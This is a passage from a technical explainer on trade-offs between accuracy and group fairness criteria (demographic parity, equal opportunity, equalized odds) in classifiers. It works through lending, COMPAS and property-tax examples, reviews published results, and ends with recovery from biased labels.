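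**Small groups need much more data than their share suggests.** The margin of error depends on the number of people in the smaller group, and halving it takes four times as many people. Searching for fair cutoffs takes even more data. For demographic parity, Sharma and colleagues' guarantee with 95% confidence requires at least 880 records if a group makes up 10% of the population, and at least 88,000 if it makes up 1%. These are worst-case figures, so fewer records may be enough in practice.

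**A fitted model may not be the Bayes-optimal classifier.** Scores can be calibrated without using all the relevant information. If the lender gave every green applicant in the original population a score of 0.375, the scores would be calibrated, and the expected and observed error rates would both be 37.5%. Yet the best rule has an error rate of 25%. Agreement between expected and observed errors supports calibration, but doesn't show that the rule is the best possible.

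A weak model can have a smaller gap in false positive rates between groups than a good one. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County and supposed that a court detains everyone with a risk of at least 25%. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders detained, was much higher for black defendants than for white ones. They then merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in a set the set's average risk. The two false positive rates became equal only when the area under the ROC curve for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

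A practical safeguard is to try more features and more flexible models. If the error falls on new data, the earlier model wasn't optimal, and its gap between groups is weak evidence about whether accuracy and fairness are compatible. If the error doesn't fall, the conclusion applies only to the features the lender has.

### Why exact equality is rare

If scores vary continuously, almost any change in one group's scores changes its true positive rate but not the other group's. Equal opportunity requires these two unrelated rates to be equal, and equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Symmetry or coarse features can make equal rates more likely, as earlier examples showed, but differences between the groups in base rates and in how well the features predict usually make them less likely.

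In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel report that 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. A simple model shows how much this difference matters by itself. Suppose the court sees one normally distributed number that is equally informative in both groups, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76. With a cutoff of 25% on the true risk, the rates of detention are:

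| | Base rate | Detained among reoffenders | Detained among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 21% | 61% | 23% |
| White defendants | 12% | 35% | 8% |

The groups in this model have identical ROC curves, so the gaps of 26 and 15 points come entirely from the difference in base rates. The real predictions were also about equally good for both groups, with areas under the curve of 0.76 and 0.75.

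Fitted models generally have gaps between groups too. Yu and colleagues' unweighted regressions had gaps in true positive rates of 4 to 23 percentage points on Adult, COMPAS and the credit-card data. We can't tell from fitted models whether the best possible classifier would have a gap, but these results give no sign that equality is common.

### Accuracy limits on three datasets

The features may also separate positives from negatives better in one group than in the other. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, measured this separation by the total variation distance between the feature distributions of positives and negatives. They compared white people with everyone else, and used the distances to calculate upper limits on the accuracy of any group-blind classifier.

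| | COMPAS | Adult | Law School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the smaller group | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Distance in the larger group | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy limit, no fairness requirement | 80.1% | 91.4% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy limit, gaps of up to 5 points | 72.3% | 90.9% | 74.3% |
| Accuracy limit, exact equalized odds | 69.5% | 89.0% | 72.4% |

The Law School data concern who will pass the bar exam. If m is the share of people with the more common label and δ is the distance between the labels in the pooled data, the limit without a fairness requirement is

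m + (1 − m)δ.

Under equalized odds, the difference between the true and false positive rates must be the same in both groups, and it can't exceed either group's distance. The smaller of the two distances therefore replaces δ. For COMPAS, this gives 0.5575 + 0.4425 × 0.3116 = 0.695.

These are upper limits on accuracy, and real classifiers may be well below them. Yu and colleagues' ordinary models were 67% accurate on COMPAS and 85% on Adult. Both figures are below the limits for exact equalized odds, so the limits don't rule out a fair classifier that is equally accurate.

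The distances are also uncertain. Zhong and Tandon estimated them with small neural networks, using a method that in principle finds a lower bound on the distance. If an estimate is too low, the limit calculated from it is also too low.

The COMPAS distances are not consistent with each other. They were 0.31 and 0.34 within the groups but 0.55 in the pooled data. The pooled distance can exceed both group distances only to the extent that race itself helps to predict the label. White defendants made up 34% of the data, and their base rate was 39% according to Chouldechova's figures, so they were about 30% of reoffenders and 37% of the rest. With those shares, the pooled distance could be at most 0.38. At that distance, the limit without a fairness requirement would fall to about 72%, and equalized odds would lower it by about 3 points instead of 11.

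The distance is greater in the larger group in all three datasets, as one would expect if the features suit the majority better. But the differences are only 0.02 to 0.05, and the problem with the COMPAS estimates makes differences that small weak evidence.

### What "almost always" means

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves the most general result on how rarely fairness can be achieved without loss. Its running example is a college that can admit only a fixed share of applicants. The paper considers a family of decision makers who may value diversity differently, but who agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every decision maker in the family prefers the same alternative policy that also stays within the admissions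 limit.

The main theorem concerns causal criteria such as counterfactual equalized odds, which compares groups' admission rates separately among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. A corollary is that, for almost every joint distribution of features and outcomes, every policy that satisfies ordinary equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated.

"Almost every" is easiest to define when features, groups and outcomes can combine in only m ways. A population is then a list of m proportions that add up to 1, and a statement holds for almost every population if the exceptions have zero volume among all such lists. A population picked at random from any smooth distribution then has zero probability of being an exception. Nilforoshan and colleagues use an extension of this idea to infinitely many combinations.

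The proof first shows that, given the limit on admissions and the equality for one label, at most one policy could be both fair and undominated. Almost any small change to the population then breaks the equality for the other label. Because the argument uses both labels, it doesn't cover equal opportunity alone.

The corollary doesn't quite cover accuracy either, because it keeps the value of admitting each applicant fixed while the population varies. For a lender that wants as few errors as possible, accepting an applicant has value 2η − 1, which changes with the population. But a similar argument works for any table of counts like the lender's. A small change in one group's proportions alters that group's true positive rate but not the most accurate decisions. The set of tables in which the most accurate rule satisfies equal opportunity therefore has zero volume, except for tables in which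 that rule accepts everyone or rejects everyone.

The corollary also requires that no sizeable share of applicants have exactly the same value to the decision maker. Nilforoshan and colleagues give a counterexample in which half of the applicants are tied and the college can admit three quarters of all applicants, so it has to choose among the tied ones. It can predict their outcomes well enough to run a separate lottery for each combination of group and outcome. By adjusting the lotteries, it can satisfy equalized odds without reducing the total value of the applicants it admits, even if the population changes slightly.

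The theorem concerns only whether the gap between groups is exactly zero, not how large it is. A population fails the conditions whether its most accurate classifier has a gap of a tenth of a point or 40 points. Someone who would accept a gap of a few points therefore can't conclude from the theorem that accuracy and fairness conflict, and has to measure the gap.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

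Corbett-Davies and Goel object to using error rates as a test of fairness at all. They would usually apply one cutoff to everyone's estimated risk, so that people with the same risk get the same decision. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, this rule generally gives them different error rates.

Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A rule's strictness depends on how it treats people at the margin, meaning those right at the cutoff, but its error rates also count people far from the cutoff. A group's higher false positive rate may therefore mean that the group faces a stricter standard, or just that more of its members are high-risk.

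Suppose 100 defendants from a group would not reoffend, and a court detains 30 of them. The police then start arresting people in that group for minor drug offences, and the court sees 50 more low-risk defendants and releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 30% to 20%, although no one is better off and 50 more people have been arrested. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a case like this to show that a group's error rate can fall while its treatment gets worse.

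They also argue that equalising the rates can harm both groups. In Broward County, the 25% cutoff would be right if society were willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The best way to equalise false positive rates would then be cutoffs of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text has these numbers the other way round, but only this order fits its discussion.) The court would detain white defendants whose risk doesn't justify detention and release black defendants whose risk does. Much of the resulting crime would fall on black communities.

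The main reply is Hardt and colleagues' argument, described earlier, that equalized odds puts the burden of uncertainty on the decision maker. In the green middle band, the most accurate rule denies loans to 120 people who would have repaid, because the lender can't tell them apart from those who would default. Under the group-blind rule, the lender instead bears the losses from 150 defaults.

Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that a gap in false positive rates needn't come from poor information. Their predictions were slightly better for black defendants, but black defendants still had a much higher false positive rate. They add that a decision maker could equalise the rates by making its predictions worse, as in the merging experiment.

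The second point is a weaker objection to equalized odds than to equal false positive rates alone. Equalized odds requires both groups to share a point on or below each group's ROC curve. Making predictions worse for one group lowers that group's curve, which can never make a better shared point available, so a lender gains nothing by discarding information.

The first point is harder to answer because, when a gap comes from different base rates, better information is certain to remove it only as prediction becomes perfect. The incentive argument is therefore strongest when one group's outcomes are harder to predict than the other's.

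The remaining disagreement is about whom to compare. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare people with the same risk, while equalized odds requires equal error rates among people with the same outcome. Under a single cutoff of one half, blue and green repayers in the middle band get different decisions because their risks differ, even though both would have repaid. No calculation can decide which comparison matters more. A gap in error rates shows that the most accurate rule violates equalized odds, but it isn't evidence that the rule uses a stricter cutoff for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to equalized odds also relies on correct risk estimates, which biased labels can distort.

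### Accuracy and fairness rising together

Some studies find that more accurate models are also fairer, which may seem to contradict this. The largest, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), covers property taxes in the United States. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. The estimates for cheaper homes tend to be too high relative to their prices, so their owners pay too large a share. The study treats this regressivity as the unfairness to reduce.

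The data cover 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, in about 95% of counties. Assessments were regressive in 98% of these counties, and counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones. Smith and colleagues then ran two experiments, each comparing one model with another that had more information.

| Added information | Counties tested | Significant changes in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved |
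|---|---|---|---|
| More features of each property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 |

In the first experiment, the basic model used only three features of a property and the time of sale. In the second, it used the county's existing assessment and the time of sale, so the improvement is measured against current practice. More than half of the counties in the first experiment, and about 85% in the second, had no significant change in both measures.

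The two improve together because a model with little information gives estimates close to the average price, so it overestimates cheap homes and underestimates expensive ones. Better information spreads the estimates out, which reduces both errors and regressivity.

Correcting errors can make assessments more accurate but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals mostly fix overestimates of expensive homes, so they can make the assessments more accurate on average while shifting more of the tax onto cheaper homes.

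The study predicts prices rather than classes and measures fairness by home value rather than by error rates in demographic groups, so its results can't show how often equalized odds is compatible with accuracy. Smith and colleagues also note that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already use the best available methods.

The joint gains are consistent with the theorems, which compare the best fair rule with the most accurate rule when both use the same information. A fitted model may be worse than either rule, and new features can improve both. Suppose, for example, that a badly fitted model for the lender's population accepts blue applicants from the middle and high bands but no green applicants.

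| Rule | Errors among 1,800 applicants | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly fitted model | 550 | 90 points | 40 points |
| Most accurate rule | 450 | 40 points | 30 points |
| Best group-blind rule | 480 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the badly fitted model with the most accurate rule removes 100 errors and narrows both gaps. Replacing it with the group-blind rule removes 70 errors and closes both gaps. A lender that had used only the badly fitted model before switching to the group-blind rule could truthfully report that fairness had improved its accuracy. Accuracy and equalized odds conflict only for a lender that already makes fewer than 480 errors.

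## Finding the most accurate fair classifier when the conditions fail

The lender's most accurate rule makes 450 errors and leaves a 40-point gap in true positive rates, because it accepts middle-band applicants only if they are blue. The lender could close this gap by accepting the green middle band, which contains 120 repayers and 150 defaulters and would add 30 errors. Refusing the blue middle band, which contains 200 repayers and 150 defaulters, would also close the gap but add 50 errors, so accepting the green band is more accurate. When there are many scores instead of three bands, the lender can make such comparisons by adding a penalty for the gap to the number of errors.

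### A penalty for the gap

Suppose the lender minimises

error rate + t × gap,

where the gap is the blue group's rate minus the green group's rate and t is the price. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, solved a problem of this form, and Zeng and colleagues worked out what price brings the gap within a chosen tolerance.

Accepting an applicant instead of refusing them changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2η. It also changes the gap. Let m be the share of all applicants who belong to a group, m⁺ the share who belong to it and would repay, and m⁻ the share who belong to it and would default. Under demographic parity, accepting a blue applicant widens the gap in proportion to 1/m_blue, while accepting a green one narrows it in proportion to 1/m_green. Under equal opportunity only repayers count, so these amounts become η/m⁺_blue and η/m⁺_green.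 The lender should then accept a blue applicant when

2η − 1 > tη / m⁺_blue,

and solving for η gives a fixed cutoff on the score. The other cases work in the same way.

| What must be equal | Blue cutoff | Green cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted (demographic parity) | ½ + t/(2m_blue) | ½ − t/(2m_green) |
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | 1/(2 − t/m⁺_blue) | 1/(2 + t/m⁺_green) |
| False positive rate | (m⁻_blue + t)/(2m⁻_blue + t) | (m⁻_green − t)/(2m⁻_green − t) |

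(One corollary in the paper by Zeng and colleagues omits the 2 in the demographic parity cutoffs, but its general formula includes it.)

At t = 0, every cutoff is one half, and the rule is the ordinary Bayes-optimal classifier. Zeng and colleagues prove that raising t never raises the blue rate relative to the green one, and that moving t away from zero never lowers the error rate. The most accurate rule within the tolerance therefore uses the t closest to zero that brings the gap within it. If the ordinary classifier already meets the tolerance, t is zero and no accuracy is lost. Otherwise, t is positive if the ordinary classifier gives blue applicants the higher rate and negative if it gives green applicants the higher rate.

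For equal opportunity in the credit-band population, a penalty of 0.042 on the gap in true positive rates lowers the green cutoff to 0.444, the score of the green middle band. At this cutoff the lender is indifferent between accepting and rejecting applicants in that band, and accepting all of them closes the gap. The result is the rule with 480 errors that also satisfies equalized odds.

Demographic parity requires a lottery in this population. Once the lender accepts the green middle band, it accepts 65% of blue applicants and 58.75% of green ones overall. It can close the remaining 6.25-point gap with the fewest errors by refusing a random 18% of the blue middle band, which brings the total to about 489 errors. Zeng and colleagues' general formula includes such lotteries for scores that many people share. If scores vary continuously, almost nobody is exactly at a cutoff, and no single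 criterion in the table requires a lottery.

### The price when the densities match

The next example uses the earlier population in which the lender's number has a standard deviation of 1 and is centred on 0 for defaulters and 2 for repayers in both groups. The base rates are 0.5 for blue and 0.2 for green, and the groups are the same size.

| Most accurate rule under | Blue score cutoff | Green score cutoff | Blue true and false positive rates | Green true and false positive rates | Accuracy |
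|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness criterion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 84%, 16% | 62%, 5% | 86.5% |
| Equalized odds | 0.65 | 0.32 | 76%, 10% | 76%, 10% | 85.2% |
| Demographic parity | 0.82 | 0.18 | 59%, 4% | 86%, 18% | 80.3% |

Requiring equalized odds lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points. The most accurate rule that satisfies it is the group-blind cutoff of 1.31 found earlier. Requiring only equal opportunity leads to the same rule and the same reduction in accuracy here, because equal true positive rates already require both groups to have the same cutoff on the number.

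With 1,000 applicants in each group, total errors rise from 271 to 295, but who is affected changes much more. Refusals of applicants who would repay fall from 76 to 49 in the green group and rise from 79 to 122 in the blue group. Bad loans rise from 36 to 76 in the green group and fall from 79 to 48 in the blue group.

Demographic parity reduces accuracy five times as much because the groups' base rates differ by 30 points. To accept the same share of each group, the lender has to refuse blue applicants who have an 80% chance of repaying and accept green applicants who have a 20% chance. It then refuses 41% of the blue applicants who would repay and only 14% of the green ones, which reverses the original gap.

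Partial fairness can reduce accuracy much less than exact fairness does. Zeng and colleagues prove that the lowest possible error is a convex function of the gap, so each further point of reduction in the gap raises the error at least as much as the one before. In this population, the gap in true positive rates starts at 22 points. Reducing it to 10 points lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, and removing the rest lowers it by another 0.9.

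The lender can also get the fair rule from an ordinary training program by weighting the training records. Zeng and colleagues weight a group's positive records in proportion to 1 − H and its negative records in proportion to H, where H is the group's fair cutoff. This moves the group's cutoff from one half to H. For the equalized odds rule above, these weights make both groups' base rates 35%, the base rate of the pooled population. Kamiran and Calders's weights do the same, so they produce the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds when the densities match. In other populations the right weights depend on t, and the lender has to search for t by retraining the model several times.

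### Equalized odds and random decisions

Equalized odds is harder to achieve when the groups have different ROC curves, because every group needs the same true and false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues solve this with random decisions. If the lender uses one cutoff for some randomly chosen applicants in a group and a different cutoff for the rest, the group's rates lie on the straight line between two points on its ROC curve. By mixing cutoffs, the lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. The lender then looks for the best point in the region where all the groups overlap, since every group can reach the same rates there.

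When both groups share a point, the total number of errors depends only on that point and on P, the base rate of the whole population. The best shared point is therefore where a line with slope (1 − P)/P last touches the overlap.

In the fully balanced population with one yes-or-no feature, the ordinary rule has an error rate of 20%, with false and true positive rates of (40%, 100%) in group 0 and (0%, 60%) in group 1. The edges of the two regions cross at (28.6%, 71.4%), the most accurate point they share. To reach it, the decision maker accepts a random 71.4% of people with "yes" in group 0, and everyone with "yes" plus a random 28.6% of people with "no" in group 1. This raises the error rate to 28.6%.

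Without a lottery, no useful classifier satisfies equalized odds in this population. For each group, the decision maker can only accept nobody, everybody, the people with "yes" or the people with "no". Only accepting nobody or accepting everybody gives both groups the same true and false positive rates, and both rules are wrong half the time.

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, give exact conditions for a deterministic classifier to satisfy equalized odds. Each decision must occur in every group, and the accepted feature values must contain the same share of positives from every group and the same share of negatives from every group. The second condition is essentially equalized odds stated in terms of the features. Tang and Zhang call it a strong constraint, since choosing a classifier for accuracy does nothing to ensure that it meets the condition.

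They also prove that if a classifier beats guessing in every group, randomizing some of its decisions can make it satisfy equalized odds while still beating guessing. This works because each group's region includes some space above the diagonal near the corner (0%, 0%), so the regions overlap there. If the original classifier is no better than guessing in one group, that group's region shrinks to the diagonal, and so does the overlap.

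When features are continuous, a lender can avoid lotteries but may have to accept some applicants who are riskier than those it refuses. Suppose half of each group repays, and the lender's number is centred on 0 for defaulters in both groups, 2 for blue repayers and 1 for green repayers. Blue applicants are easier to predict, so the green ROC curve lies below the blue one, and the best shared point is the best green point, where the lender accepts 31% of defaulters and 69% of repayers. Following Hardt and colleagues, the lender can bring blue applicants to that point by refusing those below −0.27, accepting those above 2.27 and flipping a coin for the 59% in between. It could reach the same point without a coin by accepting blue applicants between 1 and 3.03 and those below −1.03, but it would then refuse the safest blue applicants and accept the riskiest.

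| Most accurate rule under | Blue accuracy | Green accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness criterion | 84.1% | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| Equal opportunity | 83.6% | 68.4% | 76.0% |
| Equalized odds | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Equalized odds lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, while equal opportunity lowers it by only 0.6 points. The entire loss under equalized odds comes from worse decisions about blue applicants, and no green applicant gets a different decision. Equal opportunity also needs no lottery. Hardt and colleagues show that if the ROC curves are continuous, one fixed cutoff for each group can always produce the required true positive rate.

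This example also contradicts a theorem of Zeng and colleagues, which says that for any positive tolerance, one fixed cutoff per group gives the most accurate rule under equalized odds. With a tolerance of one percentage point, fixed cutoffs satisfy the criterion only near the corners of the plot, where the two curves meet. The best such rule is about 55% accurate, compared with at least 69% for a rule that makes some decisions at random. Their formula can apply only when the best shared point doesn't require random decisions.

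### Scores are worth more than decisions

A lender that buys a finished model may receive only its yes-or-no decisions and not the scores. It can still correct the decisions with lotteries, but it loses more accuracy than it would with the scores. In the population with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a lender that has only the most accurate rule's decisions does best by giving both groups a false positive rate of 12% and a true positive rate of 65%. This lowers accuracy from 86.5% to 79.8%, compared with 85.2% if it had the scores.

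Tang and Zhang prove that correcting decisions after training is never more accurate than building equalized odds into training with the same features, and is often less accurate. But Hardt and colleagues prove that a correction after training can produce the most accurate fair rule if it uses the true score and the group. People in the same group with the same score have the same chance of repaying, so the lender can replace any rule based on their other features with one that accepts the same share of them at random, without changing the error rates or accuracy.

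An estimated score is nearly as good as the true score if their ROC curves are close. For each combination of group and label, Hardt and colleagues compare the shares of people that the two scores place above the same cutoff, and take the largest difference across all cutoffs. If none of these differences exceeds d, some equalized odds rule based on the estimated score has an error rate within 2√2 × d of the lowest possible one. If d is 1 percentage point, for example, that rule's accuracy is at most about 2.8 points below the best possible.

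Tang and Zhang compared several methods on real data, using logistic regression in each. Hardt and colleagues' method came closest to equalized odds but did not have the lowest test error. Tang and Zhang have reservations about random decisions where the stakes are high. Equalized odds applies to groups and doesn't limit what happens to individuals, so two people with identical records can get different decisions. Random decisions may also fail in practice, for example if applicants keep applying until they are accepted.

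### When the rule may not use the group

A group-blind rule can't have a separate cutoff for each group, but it can take into account how likely a person's features are to belong to one. Let b(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x is blue, and let η(x) now be the pooled score. For demographic parity, Menon and Williamson's solution is to accept when

η(x) > ½ + λ[b(x) − m_blue],

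where λ is the price on a different scale. The cutoff is higher for applicants whose features are more common among blue applicants. For equal opportunity, the lender instead needs the probability that an applicant would be blue if they repaid, and the correction multiplies the score.

The lender can train one model to predict repayment and another to predict the group, then combine them. Changing λ doesn't require retraining either model. On a German credit dataset, with groups defined by whether a person was over 25, this method had a lower error rate at strict levels of fairness than a method that built the constraint into training.

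Whenever the fair rule reverses a decision of the most accurate classifier, the expected number of errors rises by |2η − 1|, which is small when the score η is near one half and large when it is near zero or one. Fairness therefore reduces accuracy a lot if the features that best predict repayment also best reveal the group.

Suppose the two groups are the same size and half of all applicants have high incomes. In both groups, 80% of applicants with high incomes repay and 20% of those with low incomes do. Income is the lender's only feature, so the most accurate rule accepts everyone with a high income and is right 80% of the time. The table shows how much accuracy the lender loses by requiring demographic parity.

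| How income relates to group | Best accuracy | Best accuracy under demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 80% | 80% |
| 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners are blue; group-blind rule | 80% | 50% |
| 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners are blue; group-aware rule | 80% | 65% |

In the second row, any difference in how the lender treats high and low earners produces a gap, so it has to treat everyone alike. In the third row, the lender can accept the same share of each group and still prefer high earners within each. An address that reveals the group would help a group-blind lender in the same way, even if it didn't help predict repayment. Removing features because they are related to the group can therefore increase the accuracy lost by requiring demographic parity.

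### Fairness as a small gap in group error

Economists have studied a different measure of fairness, the gap between the groups' overall error rates. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) assume that people may disagree about how much this gap matters, but that everyone prefers one rule to another if neither group's error rate is higher, the gap is no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the results that no available rule improves on in this way.

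The form of the most accurate fair classifier depends on how the two groups' errors compare under each of two rules, the best one for blue applicants and the best one for green applicants. Both rules use the same inputs.

- The inputs are **group-balanced** if each group has the lower error under its own best rule.
- They are **group-skewed** if the same group has the lower error under both rules.

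(The full definition also deals with ties.)

The credit bands are group-balanced. Accepting the middle and high bands is best for blue applicants and gives error rates of 25% for blue and 28.75% for green. Accepting only the high band is best for green applicants and gives 30% for blue and 25% for green. The frontier connects these two results, so moving along it lowers one group's error rate and raises the other's. If the lender accepts the high band and a random 57% of the middle band, both groups have an error rate of 27.1%.

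Another population in the paper is group-skewed. Half of each group is truly positive, and a yes-or-no score matches the truth for three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other. Following the score is most accurate for both groups and gives error rates of 25% and 33%. A group-blind rule can reduce this gap only by ignoring the score for some people, which raises both error rates. Closing the gap completely requires ignoring the score for everyone, and both error rates then reach 50%.

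In general, the frontier for skewed inputs has an additional part where the gap narrows as both groups' errors rise. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version of the paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in May 2026, states in its abstract that reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" here means that someone who prefers better results in the sense above could choose to do this, not that everyone should.

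If the rule may use group membership, the lender can minimise each group's error separately. Liang and colleagues show that the worse-off group then has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier, and the gap narrows only as the other group's error rises. The most accurate rule therefore has a gap of zero only if the groups' lowest possible errors are equal, as they are for the credit bands. In the skewed example, the lender could follow the score for the worse-off group, whose error rate is 33%, and add noise to the other group's scores until its error rate is also 33%. Both error rates are then much lower than 50%, but adding the noise doesn't help anyone in the worse-off group.

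### Controlling the inputs instead of the rule

A regulator often can't choose the rule but can restrict the information that goes into it. In the skewed example, if the lender can't use group membership, any information in the score widens the gap, so a regulator who cares only about the gap would ban the score. If group membership is available, the regulator does better by adding noise to the better-off group's scores, which achieves the 33% result.

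Liang and colleagues prove a general version of this point for regulators who can add noise to inputs or merge their values. If group membership is available, banning another input makes every such regulator worse off, provided that the input would change some decisions in each group and the lender does better with the available information than with none. Under similar conditions, banning group membership makes every regulator worse off exactly when the other inputs are group-balanced and each group has a strictly lower error than the other under its own best rule. They apply these results to US university admissions, where the Supreme Court has ruled against considering race. A university that cares enough about fairness may now have a reason to stop using test scores. It would not have this reason if it could use race to decide how to treat the scores.

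Liang and colleagues also tested two sets of medical records for group skew. The first set covered 48,784 patients, and the task was to predict who would have the greatest health needs. The best rule they found for Black patients had error rates of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for white patients. The best one for white patients had error rates of 4.9% and 1.8%. White patients had the lower error rate under both rules, so the inputs are group-skewed, and statistical tests supported this. The second set had 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, and the task was to predict readmission to hospital. Men and women both had error rates of about 39% under the best rule found for each sex, and there was almost no conflict between accuracy and a small gap in error rates.

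The skew in the first dataset could come from different base rates rather than worse information about Black patients. High needs occur in 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients, so predicting low needs for everyone would produce three times the error rate for Black patients. When positives are rare, a higher base rate usually means more errors, even if the features are equally informative for both groups.

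### Testing whether a fairer rule exists

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, provide a way to estimate this frontier from a sample and measure the uncertainty. For each set of features, the analyst estimates how much each decision would add to each group's error. For any weights on the two groups' errors, the best rule chooses the decision with the lower weighted total. Changing the weights traces the boundary of all possible pairs of error rates, and the frontier is part of that boundary. Liu and Molinari derive how the estimated boundary varies between samples, which allows three kinds of analysis:

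- testing whether excluding an input entirely is optimal;
- testing whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier;
- estimating how far an algorithm is from the fairest point on the frontier, with a margin of error.

The test of an existing algorithm could matter in court. If an employer in the United States shows that a hiring process with a disparate impact serves a business need, a rejected candidate can still win by showing that another process would meet the need with less disparity. If an algorithm is not on the frontier, another rule is better in at least one respect and worse in none. The test doesn't settle the legal question alone, because the better rule might have lower errors but the same gap. A court may also care about a different measure, such as the share of each group hired.

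The method assumes that few people have features for which the two decisions are almost equally good. Coarse features like the credit bands can violate this assumption, so Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to such features. The noise changes the frontier that the analyst estimates, but the analyst can make this change as small as they like.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

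Someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Liang and colleagues show that every point on their frontier is the best choice for someone who minimises

γ_blue × blue error + γ_green × green error + γ_gap × gap

for some set of weights. A decision maker can therefore choose a point by stating how bad one point of the gap is compared with one point of each group's error.

When the rule may use the group, the decision maker should either close the gap completely or leave it alone. Narrowing the gap by one point always raises the better-off group's error by one point, so closing it is better if γ_gap is greater than that group's weight, and leaving it alone is better if γ_gap is smaller. In the population with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the lowest possible errors are 15.9% for blue applicants and 11.2% for green ones. Using a cutoff of 1 on the lender's number for everyone closes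 the gap by raising the green error to 15.9%. Overall accuracy falls from 86.5% to 84.1%, about half a point for each point of the gap.

For true positive rates, stopping partway can make sense because each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by more than the last. The penalty t is the accuracy that the lender gives up for the next point of reduction. In the same population, it rises from zero at the most accurate rule to 0.115 when the gap closes. A lender willing to give up 0.06 points of accuracy for each point of reduction would stop when about 10 points remain, and one willing to give up 0.12 would close the gap completely.

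## Working with data whose features or labels are biased

The losses of accuracy calculated so far are for the population that the lender's records describe. If the records are wrong, a rule can be less accurate on the records but more accurate for the actual applicants. The most accurate rule for the records may then be unfair even though the most accurate rule for the applicants is fair.

Suppose 1,000 blue and 1,000 green applicants each have a good or a poor credit file. In both groups, half of the files are good, 80% of applicants with good files repay, and 20% of those with poor files do. But the lender has mistakenly recorded half of the green applicants who repaid as defaulters.

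| | Truly repay | Truly default | Recorded as repaying | Recorded as defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, good file | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Blue, poor file | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Green, good file | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Green, poor file | 100 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

In the records, only 40% of green applicants with good files repay, so the rule that makes the fewest errors on the records refuses every green applicant. Here is how the rules that are most accurate on the records perform, with and without a fairness criterion.

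| Most accurate rule on the records under | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness criterion | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity | 72.5% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | 67.5% | 75% |

Requiring equal opportunity lowers accuracy on the recorded data by 5 points but raises accuracy on the true population by 15 points. The resulting rule accepts everyone with a good file. This is the most accurate rule for the true population, so a lender who cared only about accuracy would benefit from imposing equal opportunity.

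### Wrong labels and missing records

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove when this works. Let h be the most accurate group-aware rule on the true population. They assume that h accepts the same share p of each group, and that a person's true label differs from h's decision with probability ε, regardless of group and features. Every score is then either 1 − ε or ε, and both groups have the same base rate, so the true population is an ideal distribution.

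Only the disadvantaged group's records are biased. This group makes up a share m of the population, and its records can go wrong in three ways:

- each positive stays in the data with probability β₁, and otherwise goes missing;
- each negative stays in the data with probability β₀;
- each positive that stays is relabelled as negative with probability ν.

The lender can recover h by imposing a fairness criterion if h still satisfies the criterion on the biased records and no other rule that satisfies it has fewer recorded errors.

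Equal opportunity passes the first test because the bias is unrelated to the features. In the example, h accepts 400 of the 500 green applicants who truly repay and 200 of the 250 who are recorded as repaying. The true positive rate is therefore 80% with either set of labels, the same as for blue applicants.

The second test depends on the advantaged group. Refusing every green applicant would reduce recorded errors, but under equal opportunity the lender would also have to refuse every blue repayer. Blum and Stangl show that only refusing everyone and accepting everyone can beat h, and that h has fewer recorded errors than both when

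(1 − m)(1 − 2ε) + m[(1 − ε)β₁(1 − 2ν) − εβ₀] > 0

(1 − m)(1 − 2ε) + m[(1 − ε)β₀ − εβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

In the example, m is 0.5, ε is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and no records are missing, so the expressions equal 0.2 and 0.7. If the lender had mislabelled 90% of green repayers, the first expression would be −0.12, and the best equal opportunity rule on the records would refuse all 2,000 applicants. Recovery is easier when the disadvantaged group is smaller. If that group is at most a third of the population and ε is below a quarter, both conditions hold however severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positives and some negatives remain.

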